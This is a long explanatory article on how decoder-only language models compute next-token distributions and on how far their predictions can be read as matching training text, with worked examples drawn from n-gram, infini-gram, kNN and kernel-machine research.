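# How to interpret what decoder-only language models compute from context and training data

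## What does a decoder-only language model compute at each step?

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every item that could come next. A chatbot writes an answer by repeatedly computing these probabilities, picking one item and adding it to the text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and most of its successors use a design called the decoder-only transformer. The name comes from the first transformer, published in 2017, which had an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output. The later models keep roughly the decoder half.

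Anyone with a model's files can write down every multiplication it performs, but people disagree about how to interpret the computation. One popular view is that the model matches its context against its training text and continues the context as that text continued. Whether this is right depends largely on what "matches" means, and the arithmetic rules out some meanings.

At each step, a decoder-only language model computes a next-token distribution, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the vocabulary is a fixed set of tokens, usually between ten thousand and a hundred thousand. The model computes the distribution from its context and its weights. The context is all the tokens the model has as input at that step, and the part the user supplies is the prompt. The weights are numbers that are set in training and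 stay the same while the model generates text. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them.

### One prompt from start to finish

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the prompt "Thanks for all the", for which "fish" is a plausible next word. The model first replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. Each number selects one row of the embedding matrix, a table with a learned vector for every token. In the 2017 transformer, these vectors had 512 entries. In the simplest scheme for encoding position, the model then adds a second vector that represents the token's place in the sequence.

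Four vectors now enter a stack of identically built blocks, 12 in the smallest GPT-3 and 96 in the largest. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. Each block changes the hidden states first by attention and then by a feed-forward layer.

Attention is the only operation that carries information from one position to another. A block has several attention heads working side by side, and each head uses three weight matrices to turn every hidden state into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for how much the first should draw on the second. Stack the queries, keys and values of all positions as the rows of Q, K and V, write d for the length of a query, and the whole operation is

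softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, giving positive weights that add up to one. Dividing the scores by √d keeps them from growing so large that training becomes unstable. Before the softmax, a causal mask sets every score between a position and a later position to minus infinity, so the later position gets a weight of zero. The position of "for" can therefore draw on "Thanks" and on itself, but not on "all". Without the mask, the model could copy the token it was being trained to predict.

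To illustrate this step with invented numbers, suppose a head computes the query (2, 0, 1, 1) at the last position, which holds the token "the". The query has four entries, so √d is 2.

| Position | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 | (1, 0) |
| for | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 | (0, 2) |
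| all | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | (0, 1) |
| the | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | (1, 1) |

The head's output is (0.73, 0.54), the weighted sum of the values, with more than half of the weight on "Thanks". A different first word would have a different key and value, so the output would change, but the matrices that produce the keys and values would stay the same.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), identifies attention as kernel smoothing, which Nadaraya and Watson published independently in 1964. Kernel smoothing estimates the value at a new point by averaging the values at known points, with more weight on the similar ones. So every block contains a similarity-weighted average, but it compares positions in the present context and uses no training passages. Accounts that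 describe the model as matching its input to training passages get some of their plausibility from this average.

A further matrix brings the heads' outputs back to full length, and the model adds the result to the hidden state. The feed-forward layer then treats each position on its own. In the 2017 design it multiplies the 512 numbers by one matrix to get 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 512. The model adds this result to the hidden state as well. (Small rescaling steps, called layer normalization, keep the numbers in a workable range.)

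Each part adds its output to the hidden state, so the hidden state at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. The paper also considers a transformer with no blocks, which can use only the current token to predict the next one. At best, it can reproduce how often each token follows each other token, as "Obama" follows "Barack", so any use of the wider context has to come from the blocks.

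After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position, "the", by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the scores into the next-token distribution. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because the hidden state is a running sum, the final scores can be written as a sum of contributions from each head, each feed-forward layer and the embedding. Researchers use this to find which parts raised or lowered the score of "fish". The method measures only each part's direct effect on the scores, so it misses how earlier layers change what later heads add.

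Everything up to here is deterministic. Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that chance enters when a separate procedure draws a token from the distribution. That procedure may first sharpen or flatten the distribution with a setting called temperature, or exclude the least likely tokens. It then appends the drawn token, say "fish", and the model runs again. A single answer therefore shows only a small part of what the model computed. If the likeliest token had probability 0.45 at every step, sampling from the unadjusted distribution would pick it seven times in a row only about once in 270 tries.

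### Where the training text comes in

Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next in a large body of text. With θ for the weights and N training sequences x, the loss to minimise is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | tokens before xₜ in sequence i)

If the model gives "fish" a probability of 0.25 where the text has "fish", that position adds 1.39 to the summed loss. At a probability of 0.5, it would add 0.69. The training program computes the loss on a small random batch, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that loss, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats with the next batch. The causal mask makes training efficient because one pass over a passage yields a prediction at every position. Post-training later adjusts the weights again, using instructions, preferences or rewards.

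Minimising this loss is the same as maximum-likelihood estimation, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Aboulalaâ points out that using the corpus frequencies directly would assign probability zero to every sequence outside the corpus. A network instead gives similar hidden states to contexts that have similar continuations, so what it learns from one context carries over to contexts that are not in the corpus.

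Shalizi sketches the matching account in its most literal form, in which the model finds contexts in the training data that resemble the current one and draws the next word from the distribution of words that followed them. The notebook then lists problems with this sketch, including that nobody keeps the training data for comparison. The model has only its weights, which take up far less space than the corpus. If two training runs on different corpora ended at identical weights, the resulting models would respond identically to every prompt.

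So the training text affects the output only through the weights. The prompt affects it through the hidden states, without changing the weights. Once the prompt drops out of the context, it can affect later tokens only through text the model generated while the prompt was still there. When a chatbot searches the web, the pages it finds enter the context and behave like part of the prompt. The weights could still store passages so faithfully that using them resembles a search, but anyone who argues that the model works by matching has to say what form the stored text takes.

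### Generation as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Text generation is a Markov chain if the state is the whole window of visible tokens, even though the next token can depend on a word from many pages back. Each step appends a new token, with the probability that the model assigns to it, and drops the oldest token if the window is full.

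Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that any model that predicts token by token from a finite window is equivalent to a Markov chain. Their toy case has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which gives 14 states: two of length one, four of length two and eight of length three. From 101, the chain can move only to 010 or 011. They trained a small GPT-like model on a string of 40 digits, then fed it all 14 states to get the complete table of transition probabilities.

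Zekri and colleagues show that such a chain settles into a single long-run distribution regardless of the prompt, and that temperature affects how soon. Their toy model needed about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, and had not settled after a million steps at 0.2. Shalizi points out that a model with a finite window cannot exactly represent a source that emits 0s in runs of any length and 1s only in runs of even length. Predicting this source takes a single bit of memory, which records whether the current run of 1s is odd or even so far, but the model cannot determine this once the run is long enough that its start falls outside the window.

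The theorem doesn't explain how the model arrives at its probabilities, because the proof assumes nothing about the inside of the model. A printed table, a program that counts word sequences and a transformer would all be the same Markov chain if they gave the same distribution for every window. Nobody could fill in the table by counting. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions at about 10^9632, against 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text, and almost every row belongs to a context that nobody has ever written. People have built Markov models of language for decades, with many tricks for handling unseen contexts, but as far as Shalizi knows, none came anywhere close to current models. Calling a language model "just a Markov chain" is correct but doesn't explain how the network fills in the rows for which it has no data, which is the interesting part.

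### Description, mechanism and cause

Saying that a model produced an answer by matching its training text could mean at least three things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. It could mean that the answer agrees with what followed similar passages in that text, which is a claim about outputs. It could mean that the model internally compares the current context with stored traces of earlier text and uses the result, which is a claim about mechanism. Or it could mean that the answer would have been different if those passages had been missing from training, which is a causal claim.

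Simple rules can predict a transformer's output well without showing how the transformer computes it. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) built prediction rules from counts of short token sequences in the training data. The rules picked the same top token as the transformer in 79% of cases on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and in 68% on Wikipedia. A model that had stored these counts would agree with the rules, but so would a model that had learned some grammar and used it to arrive at the same word.

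Looking inside a model helps show what it computes, but less decisively than one would hope. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every subset of components that might carry out the computation. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, each of which could be read as a sequence of logic gates in 535.8 different ways on average. The standard tests did not single out one mechanism even in a network this small. However, these were toy networks, not transformers, and the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several functions at once. Two 2026 papers disagree about how much it matters that a behaviour has multiple explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*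 reports that circuits with different structures were functionally interchangeable, while *Explanation Multiplicity*, which varied seven choices in the analysis, reports that its circuits were not.

The same difficulty arises in a dispute over how networks learn modular addition, which covers sums such as 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that similar networks learn different algorithms for the task. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that the supposedly different designs implement one algorithm. Checking the networks' sums could not have settled the dispute, because both proposed algorithms give correct answers.

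Explaining how a mechanism works and finding the training text that produced it require separate evidence, even when the mechanism is well established. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern in the context and promote the token that followed it. In small models with 14 million to 160 million weights, they estimated which training samples contributed most to forming these heads, then repeated the relevant stretch of training with changes to those samples. Suppressing the samples' influence delayed or held back the heads' formation, and duplicating the samples sped it up. The samples made up at most a tenth of the total, and changing an equal number of random samples had almost no effect. Many of the influential samples were repetitive XML and LaTeX markup, and one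 was a meaningless string of repeated letters, which would be hard to guess from the finished heads' behavior. Runs with and without the changes ended with heads of similar strength, so these samples mostly affected how quickly the heads formed.

For single facts too, the training text that most plainly contains a model's answer is often not the text that most affects it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used two methods to search the entire training corpus of a model with 8 billion weights for passages behind its factual answers. A keyword search put a passage stating the fact among its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, while a method that estimates each passage's effect on the weights did so for 51.5%. But when they gave the model one extra training step on a retrieved passage, the passages from the second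 method raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for those from the keyword search. The text that contained the answer and the text that affected it matched more closely in larger models and with longer training.

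## How far do its predictions follow matching passages in the training text?

Researchers test whether a model's outputs agree with what followed similar passages in its training text by comparing them with the predictions of a program that only looks up such passages. The result depends on what counts as similar. The strictest programs require the last few tokens to be identical. Others allow gaps, or accept any passage that produces a similar hidden state in the network. Looser matching fits the model's predictions better, but researchers must then also explain what determines which of the many loosely similar passages count.

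### Exact matches

The oldest program of this kind is the n-gram model. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the model estimates the probability of a token w from how often w followed the previous n − 1 tokens in the training text:

P(w | previous n − 1 tokens) = count(previous n − 1 tokens, then w) / count(previous n − 1 tokens)

A 3-gram model predicts the word after "Thanks for all the" from "all the" alone. If the training text contains "all the" 1,000 times and "all the fish" twice, "fish" gets a probability of 0.002. A larger n would let the model use "Thanks" as well, but most long runs of words never occur even in a very large corpus, so their counts are zero.

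Before neural networks took over, much of the work on language models went into smoothing, which gives some probability to word sequences that the training text lacks. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) lists the main methods. Laplace's method adds a constant to every count. Jelinek and Mercer's averages the estimates from shorter and longer sequences. Katz's uses backoff, replacing a sequence that has a count of zero with a shorter one. Kneser and Ney's, which did best on several data sets, uses the number of different words that a word has followed. "Francisco" is common but nearly always follows "San", so this method gives it little probability after other words.

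n rarely went above 5, because the table of counts grows almost exponentially with n. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the 5-gram table alone would take 28 terabytes. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removes this limit by replacing the table with the corpus and a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. This takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

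The program can then search for the longest ending of the context that occurs anywhere in the corpus. If s is that ending, the prediction is

P∞(w | context) = count(s, then w) / count(s)

Liu and colleagues call this the ∞-gram model, and they define the effective n as one more than the number of tokens in s. As an example with invented counts, suppose the prompt is "Zoe said thanks for all the". The corpus does not contain "said thanks for all the", but it contains "thanks for all the" 40 times, followed by "help" 22 times, "fish" 10 times and "memories" 8 times. The effective n is 5. The program gives "help" a probability of 0.55, "fish" 0.25, "memories" 0.20 and every other token zero. For a token like "krill", which never follows "thanks for all the" in the corpus, Katz's method would instead try "for all the krill", then "all the krill", and so on until it found a count. It would also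 have to rescale the results to make them add up to one.

For their main test, Liu and colleagues indexed 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, after removing documents that overlapped too much with the test documents. The program then predicted human-written documents token by token, and a prediction counted as correct if it gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5. The program was correct on 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model using the same corpus. Longer matches were more reliable, with over 75% of predictions correct where the effective n was 16 or more. For more than half of the tokens, every match in the corpus continued in the same way, and the program predicted 75% of those tokens correctly.

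The 47% measures how well matching predicts human writing, not how often it agrees with a language model. A good model would agree with the program on many of these tokens simply because both were right.

The same experiments also tested neural models, including Llama-2, a 2023 Meta model with up to 70 billion weights. When Llama-2 gave the actual next token almost no probability, the ∞-gram model still predicted it more than 20% of the time, and about half the time if all the matches agreed. Liu and colleagues also took a weighted average of the two models' predictions and measured its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Averaging lowered perplexity from 4.65 to 4.20 for Llama-2 70B, and from 6.51 to 5.85 for GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6.7 billion weights.

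The GPT-J result counts against the strictest matching account, because GPT-J was trained on the Pile, the same text the program searched. If GPT-J's predictions had been identical to those from the longest match, averaging the two would have changed nothing, so they must have differed. GPT-J's predictions were also better suited to writing. In early tests the averaged model sometimes wrote worse than the neural model alone, because the ∞-gram part occasionally predicted an irrelevant token that took the text off topic.

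Early language models stayed close to familiar short phrases but combined them in new ways. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that most runs of five or more words in generated text did not occur in the training text. With models trained on Wikipedia articles, 17% to 22% of three-word runs were new, compared with 31% in human-written test articles. For runs of more than six words, the models' text had a larger share of new runs than the human text.

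*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) found that larger models repeat training text more in the Pythia family, which has models with up to 12 billion weights and public training text. Liu and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely token produces longer matches with the training text than human text has, whereas nucleus sampling, which draws at random from only the most likely tokens, produces matches about as long as those in human text.

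Post-training seems to reduce verbatim overlap with the training text. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings. At each word of a continuation, they measured the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a large collection of public text from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, from news to fiction, the human continuations had the longest matches on average, followed by those of the base models and then those of the post-trained models. However, the collection is only a stand-in for the models' training text. It probably contains little of the instruction data used in post-training, so the post-trained models may have been repeating phrases that the search could not find. Where the training text is available,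 programs such as *OLMoTrace* (2025) can show users the verbatim matches between a model's output and that text.

### Matches with gaps

An exact match requires every token to be the same, so one unusual adjective can prevent it. Nguyen's rules allow looser matches by keeping each recent token of the context (+), dropping it (−) or replacing it with a wildcard that matches any token (∗). For "the tired dog", the rule +++ searches the training text for "the tired dog", +−+ searches for "the dog", and +∗+ searches for "the", any one token, and "dog". The wildcard rule pools "the brown dog" with "the furry dog", which is a crude way to allow for the fact that the adjective may hardly affect what comes next.

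If σ is the string of symbols and S_σ(C) is what it turns the context C into, the rule's prediction is

R_σ(t | C) = count(S_σ(C), then t) / count(S_σ(C), then any token)

With up to seven tokens of context, Nguyen gives the number of distinct rules as 378. (The paper's numbers for shorter contexts run 2, 5, 13, 34, 89, 233, and the same way of counting would make the next one 610.)

In the main experiment, a transformer with 160 million weights, trained on TinyStories, predicted the tokens of 100 stories that were not in its training data, about 22,000 tokens in total. At every token, Nguyen compared the model's distribution with that of each rule and picked the closest rule, measuring distance as the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. The table gives the percentage of tokens for which the rule and the model gave the highest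 probability to the same token, for this model and for a larger one trained on Wikipedia.

| Rules allowed, with up to 7 tokens of context | TinyStories, 160 million weights | Wikipedia, 1.4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| A single backoff rule: the longest ending that occurs in training | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best of the rules that keep an unbroken ending | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Best of the rules that keep or drop tokens | 71.1% | 58.3% |
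| Best of all rules, including wildcards | 78.0% | 65.0% |

(The 79% and 68% mentioned earlier come from choosing the closest rule by a different measure.)

Only the backoff row is a prediction, because the backoff rule, a capped version of the ∞-gram model, doesn't use the transformer's output. For the other rows, Nguyen looked at the transformer's distribution and then chose the rule that most resembled it. With hundreds of rules to choose from, one will sometimes match the transformer's top token by chance. In the extreme case, a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own token, would agree with any model 100% of the time.

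Nguyen raises this objection and answers it with the distances between whole distributions, which such a trick would not make small. On TinyStories, the average distance falls from 0.466 for the backoff rule to 0.274 for the best of all the rules, so the extra rules do capture something. But the best rule still puts more than a quarter of the probability on the wrong tokens, and nearly 39% on Wikipedia. Nguyen presents the rules as a description of the transformer's predictions and doesn't try to explain why a given context calls for a given rule. An account based on matching would need that explanation to get from 56.7% to 78%. For example, after "Roxy loved to", the transformer predicted "play", and so did the rule that looks for a full stop, any token, and "loved to", but the method gives no way to tell beforehand that this was the rule to use.

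Nguyen trained five copies of the model on the same stories in different orders. Where the five copies made similar predictions, some rule usually came close to them, even for contexts that were rare in the training text. Agreement between the copies was therefore a partial guide to which predictions would resemble a rule, and a better one than how often the context had occurred.

### From short matches to long ones

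During training, a model's predictions first move closer to those of rules that use only a few tokens of context, then move away from them. In Nguyen's experiment, the distance to the predictions of rules with four tokens of context or fewer fell and then rose, while the distance to those of rules with six or seven tokens kept falling.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen found the same progression in much larger models (*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, 2025). They tested 1,418 versions of models, saved at different stages of training and ranging from 14 million to 12 billion weights, on words in sentences that were absent from the training text. The models' probabilities first tracked each word's overall frequency, then 2-gram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams, the longest the researchers measured. Mamba and RWKV, which aren't transformers,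 went through the same stages. This suggests that the progression comes from learning to predict the next token, whatever the architecture.

Michaelov and colleagues also tried to predict the models' log-probabilities from three quantities: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and the similarity of its meaning to the words before it. Early in training, when frequency mattered most, the three explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. That share then fell, most of all in the largest models, but never below half. This is a lot for three such simple quantities, though it doesn't show that the models compute them.

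Larger models' predictions follow short n-gram statistics less closely. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, gave Pythia models 3,085 unfinished sentences that psychologists had written for experiments, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The rank correlation between the models' probabilities and the scores of a 5-gram model was 0.57 for the model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. People's completions correlated with the 5-gram scores at only about 0.18, so even the larger model followed n-gram statistics more closely than people did. Removing duplicate passages from the training text weakened the models' correlation, most of all in small models. The 5-gram counts came from Wikipedia rather than Pythia's training text, so the true correlations may be higher.

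Nguyen's agreement figures hardly changed with model size. On Wikipedia, the best rule matched the top prediction of the 160-million-weight model 63.8% of the time and that of the 1.4-billion-weight model 65.0%. This doesn't contradict the other results, because Nguyen's rules could use seven tokens of context. When they could use only one, agreement fell slightly with model size, from 25.9% to 24.3%.

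All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and the comparison needs the training text, which the companies behind the strongest models do not publish. Even in 2024, Nguyen thought the best models clearly went well beyond such rules, and gave the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. Rules over categories of words or ideas might be possible, but nobody in this line of work has produced a list of them.

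### Matches between hidden states

"Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" share only the word "Dickens," but the same book titles can follow both. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) built a language model that can use such similarities because it compares hidden states, whereas earlier programs compared words. They called it the kNN language model, after the k nearest neighbors it looks up.

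They started with an ordinary decoder-only model of 247 million weights, already trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. They ran it over its training text once more and, at every position, stored two things: the vector that enters the last feed-forward layer, and the token that actually came next. To predict a new token, the program computes the same kind of vector f(c) for the current context c and finds the 1,024 stored vectors kᵢ nearest to it. Each of these neighbors votes for the token that followed it, and closer neighbors have more weight:

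p_kNN(w | c) ∝ Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(c))), summed over the neighbors i that w followed

Here d is the squared distance. The final prediction is an average of this distribution and the model's own:

p(w | c) = λ p_kNN(w | c) + (1 − λ) p_LM(w | c)

The best λ for the Wikipedia test was 0.25.

One test passage, about the first New Zealand rugby team to tour Britain, ends with "Having made a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The model alone gave that word a probability of 0.124, and the neighbors gave it 0.998. Nearly all of the neighbors' probability came from a single training passage about the team's captain, Joseph Warbrick, in which "had a lasting impact on the" was also followed by "development". Other neighbors also ended in "impact on the", followed by "district" or "game", but they were about other subjects and got almost no weight. An n-gram model using only the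 last three words could not have distinguished between these passages.

Over the whole test set, the neighbors lowered the perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Averaging the model with an n-gram model lowered it by only about 0.2 points. In another experiment, a model trained on 100 million tokens, with neighbors from a corpus of 3 billion, reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion tokens.

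Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that recognizing which contexts are alike may be easier than predicting the next word. Their results support part of the matching account by showing that a trained model's hidden states are close together for contexts with similar continuations. But looking up stored passages from the model's own training text still improved its predictions considerably. If the model already did this lookup internally, adding it from outside would have made little difference.

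Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether the gain comes from the stored passages giving the model a better memory of the training text. They trained another transformer until it could predict every token of that text perfectly, then averaged it with the original model. This improved perplexity by only 0.1, so a network that had memorized the text could not replace the neighbors.

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, showed that much of the gain from the lookup doesn't require stored passages. The lookup and the model's ordinary output layer do nearly the same thing. The output layer compares a hidden state with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The lookup compares a hidden state with an average of about 5,000 vectors per vocabulary token, and it uses the state from before the last feed-forward layer, while the output layer uses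 the state from after it. Xu and colleagues replaced the passages with a second output matrix, which had one vector per token and was trained to predict from the earlier state. With their model, the full lookup lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 19.10. The second matrix lowered it to 20.35, which they calculated was about 55% of the gain.

To save time, kNN models use a fast search that sometimes misses the true nearest neighbors. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with an exact search, perplexity worsened from 19.17 to 19.74. They suspect that a little imprecision keeps individual training passages from having too much influence. However, they could not reproduce the rest of the gain without the passages. Storing more passages kept helping, up to the full training text, but giving each token more trainable vectors did not reliably help.

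There is also a mathematical reason why neighbors in this space should have similar continuations. Balasundaram and colleagues prove a bound for any model with the usual output layer. Let L be the length of the longest vector in the unembedding matrix, and let δ be the distance between two contexts' final hidden states. Each token's score is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state, so it differs by at most Lδ between the two contexts. The logarithm of the softmax's total also differs by at most Lδ. Every log-probability therefore changes by at most 2Lδ. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is the average of these changes, so it is also at most 2Lδ.

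A model that predicts well after one training passage must therefore predict something similar after any context with a final hidden state close enough to that passage's, whether or not it has stored the passage. The bound doesn't cover how the earlier layers, where most of the computation happens, give the two contexts similar hidden states. Balasundaram and colleagues tested the idea only on 2-gram models, where they lowered perplexity by letting words with similar meanings, such as "enormous" and "big", share their counts.

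Later work also found limits to the lookup. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, report that kNN models do well on tasks that depend on memory but poorly on questions that require combining several pieces of information. The models still gave wrong answers when the researchers supplied perfect retrieval, so finding the right passages was not the only obstacle. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) found that the lookup made GPT-2's predictions of rare tokens worse, although Khandelwal and colleagues had expected rare words and facts to benefit most. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this result may not hold for current models.

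### Lookup as part of the network

Some models released in 2026 do contain a lookup keyed to exact n-grams. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes one such design, Engram. At each position, a fixed formula turns the last few tokens into row numbers in a set of large tables, and the network reads the vectors in those rows. The current hidden state then adjusts how much the vectors contribute, so the same few tokens can have different effects in different contexts. *NGM* (2026) lists several models with related designs, including LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

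These models match text literally, but each match retrieves a vector from a table, learned in training along with the other weights, rather than a stored passage or a count of what came next. The designers reason that a transformer wastes some of its capacity on fixed local patterns, which a table could handle more efficiently. *Lngram* (2026) tested a variant in models with about 2 billion weights, trained on 35 billion tokens. The variant raised scores by 1.32 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 2.15 points on a set of easy science questions. These gains are modest, and the rest of the network still does most of the computation.

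The opposite approach trains a model to reproduce a lookup's predictions without doing the lookup. *Memory Decoder* (2025) introduced a small transformer that does this, and *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) develops the method further. During training, a program searches the stored passages for the neighbors of each context and uses them to compute the kNN distribution. The transformer learns to produce that distribution from the context alone, while also learning to predict the actual next token. After training, the system averages its predictions with those of a larger language model. The transformer no longer needs the stored passages, because whatever it learned from them is in its weights.

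## In what form do the weights hold the training text?

A trained model keeps no copy of its training text. But in the simplest kind of training, an exact formula describes how each example changes the weights, and the trained network's output is a sum over all the examples, weighted by their similarity to the new input. This result is the best theoretical argument for the matching account, and its derivation also shows where the argument is weak.

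### A layer as a sum over its training inputs

Most of a transformer's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply an input vector x by a weight matrix W. (The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are linear layers, and so are the two matrices in each feed-forward layer.) Suppose plain gradient descent trains such a layer. At step t the layer receives an input xₜ, and the training program calculates how the layer's output should change to reduce the loss. That change, scaled by the learning rate, is the error signal eₜ. The program then adds eₜxₜᵀ to the matrix, which is a table of every entry of eₜ times every entry of xₜ. If W₀ is the matrix before training, the matrix afterwards is

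W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ

To see how the layer responds to a new input x, multiply both sides by x. Since xₜᵀx is a single number, the dot product of the two inputs, the result is

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ(xₜ · x)

So the output is what the untrained layer would have given, plus every error signal from training, each weighted by how similar its input was to the new one. This is the dual form of the layer, which mathematicians have known since the 1960s. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, point out that it has the form of attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query. It has no softmax, so the similarity weights can be negative and need not add up to one.

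For a small example with invented error signals, suppose W₀ is zero, training took two steps, and the new input is (0.8, 0.6).

| Training input | Error signal | Dot product with (0.8, 0.6) | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.8 | (0.4, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.25, 1) | 0.96 | (−0.24, 0.96) |

The contributions add up to (0.16, 0.96). The layer has only a matrix with the rows (0.35, −0.2) and (0.6, 0.8), and it gets the same answer by multiplying that matrix by (0.8, 0.6), without ever adding up the contributions.

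A different training history could have produced the same matrix, for example one with the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the error signals (0.35, 0.6) and (−0.2, 0.8). The finished layer therefore doesn't determine whether it compares its input with (0.6, 0.8) or with (0, 1), so using the dual form requires a record of the training inputs. Irie and colleagues saved every input during training, and they note that their analysis doesn't work on already trained models.

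They also remark that nothing is forgotten in the dual form, since each training step only adds a term. But keeping every term doesn't guarantee that the network stays accurate on earlier data, as one of their experiments shows. They trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits until it classified 97% of test digits correctly, then trained it on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell to 45%. All the terms from the digits were still in the sum, but new digits also had large dot products with the clothing pictures, whose error signals interfered. In one case the network classified a clear "1" as class 3, the label it had learned for both dresses and the digit 3.

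For language, Irie and colleagues trained a one-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, on a small set of Wikipedia articles. One test sentence, from an article about a warship, began "Her principal role". At "principal", the three training passages with the highest weights began "Her main battery guns", "Her secondary armament" and "Her primary offensive weapon", all from articles about warships. A sentence about the singer Nina Simone that began "Her first hit song" was not among them, despite its similar structure. The weights evidently reflected the topic as well as the grammar. But none of the three passages continues with "role", so copying the next word from the best match would have given the wrong answer. These are a few examples from a small network, and Irie and colleagues say they lacked the resources for the same experiment on a large transformer.

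### From one layer to the whole network

A kernel machine is a model that predicts by comparing a new input x with its training inputs xᵢ, using a similarity function K called the kernel:

y = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that gradient descent with very small steps always produces a model of roughly this form, whatever the network's architecture. The proof takes a few lines. Let f(x) be one of the network's outputs, and let ∇f(x) be its gradient, which lists how much the output would change if each weight increased slightly. Let L′ᵢ be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output for that example. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction −Σᵢ L′ᵢ∇f(xᵢ), so the output for x changes at the rate

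df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)

Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ) dt

where f₀ is the untrained network. Domingos calls the integral of ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ) the path kernel, because it follows the path of the weights during training. Two inputs are similar by this measure if changing the weights to alter the output for one also alters it for the other. For instance, if a training step on "Thanks for all the fish" also makes "fish" more likely after "Cheers for all the", the two contexts are similar at that point in training. The coefficient aᵢ is the average of −L′ᵢ along the path, weighted by this similarity, and b is f₀(x).

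Domingos concluded that deep networks memorize their training data and use it directly for prediction through a similarity function. He also thought the theorem cast doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of data.

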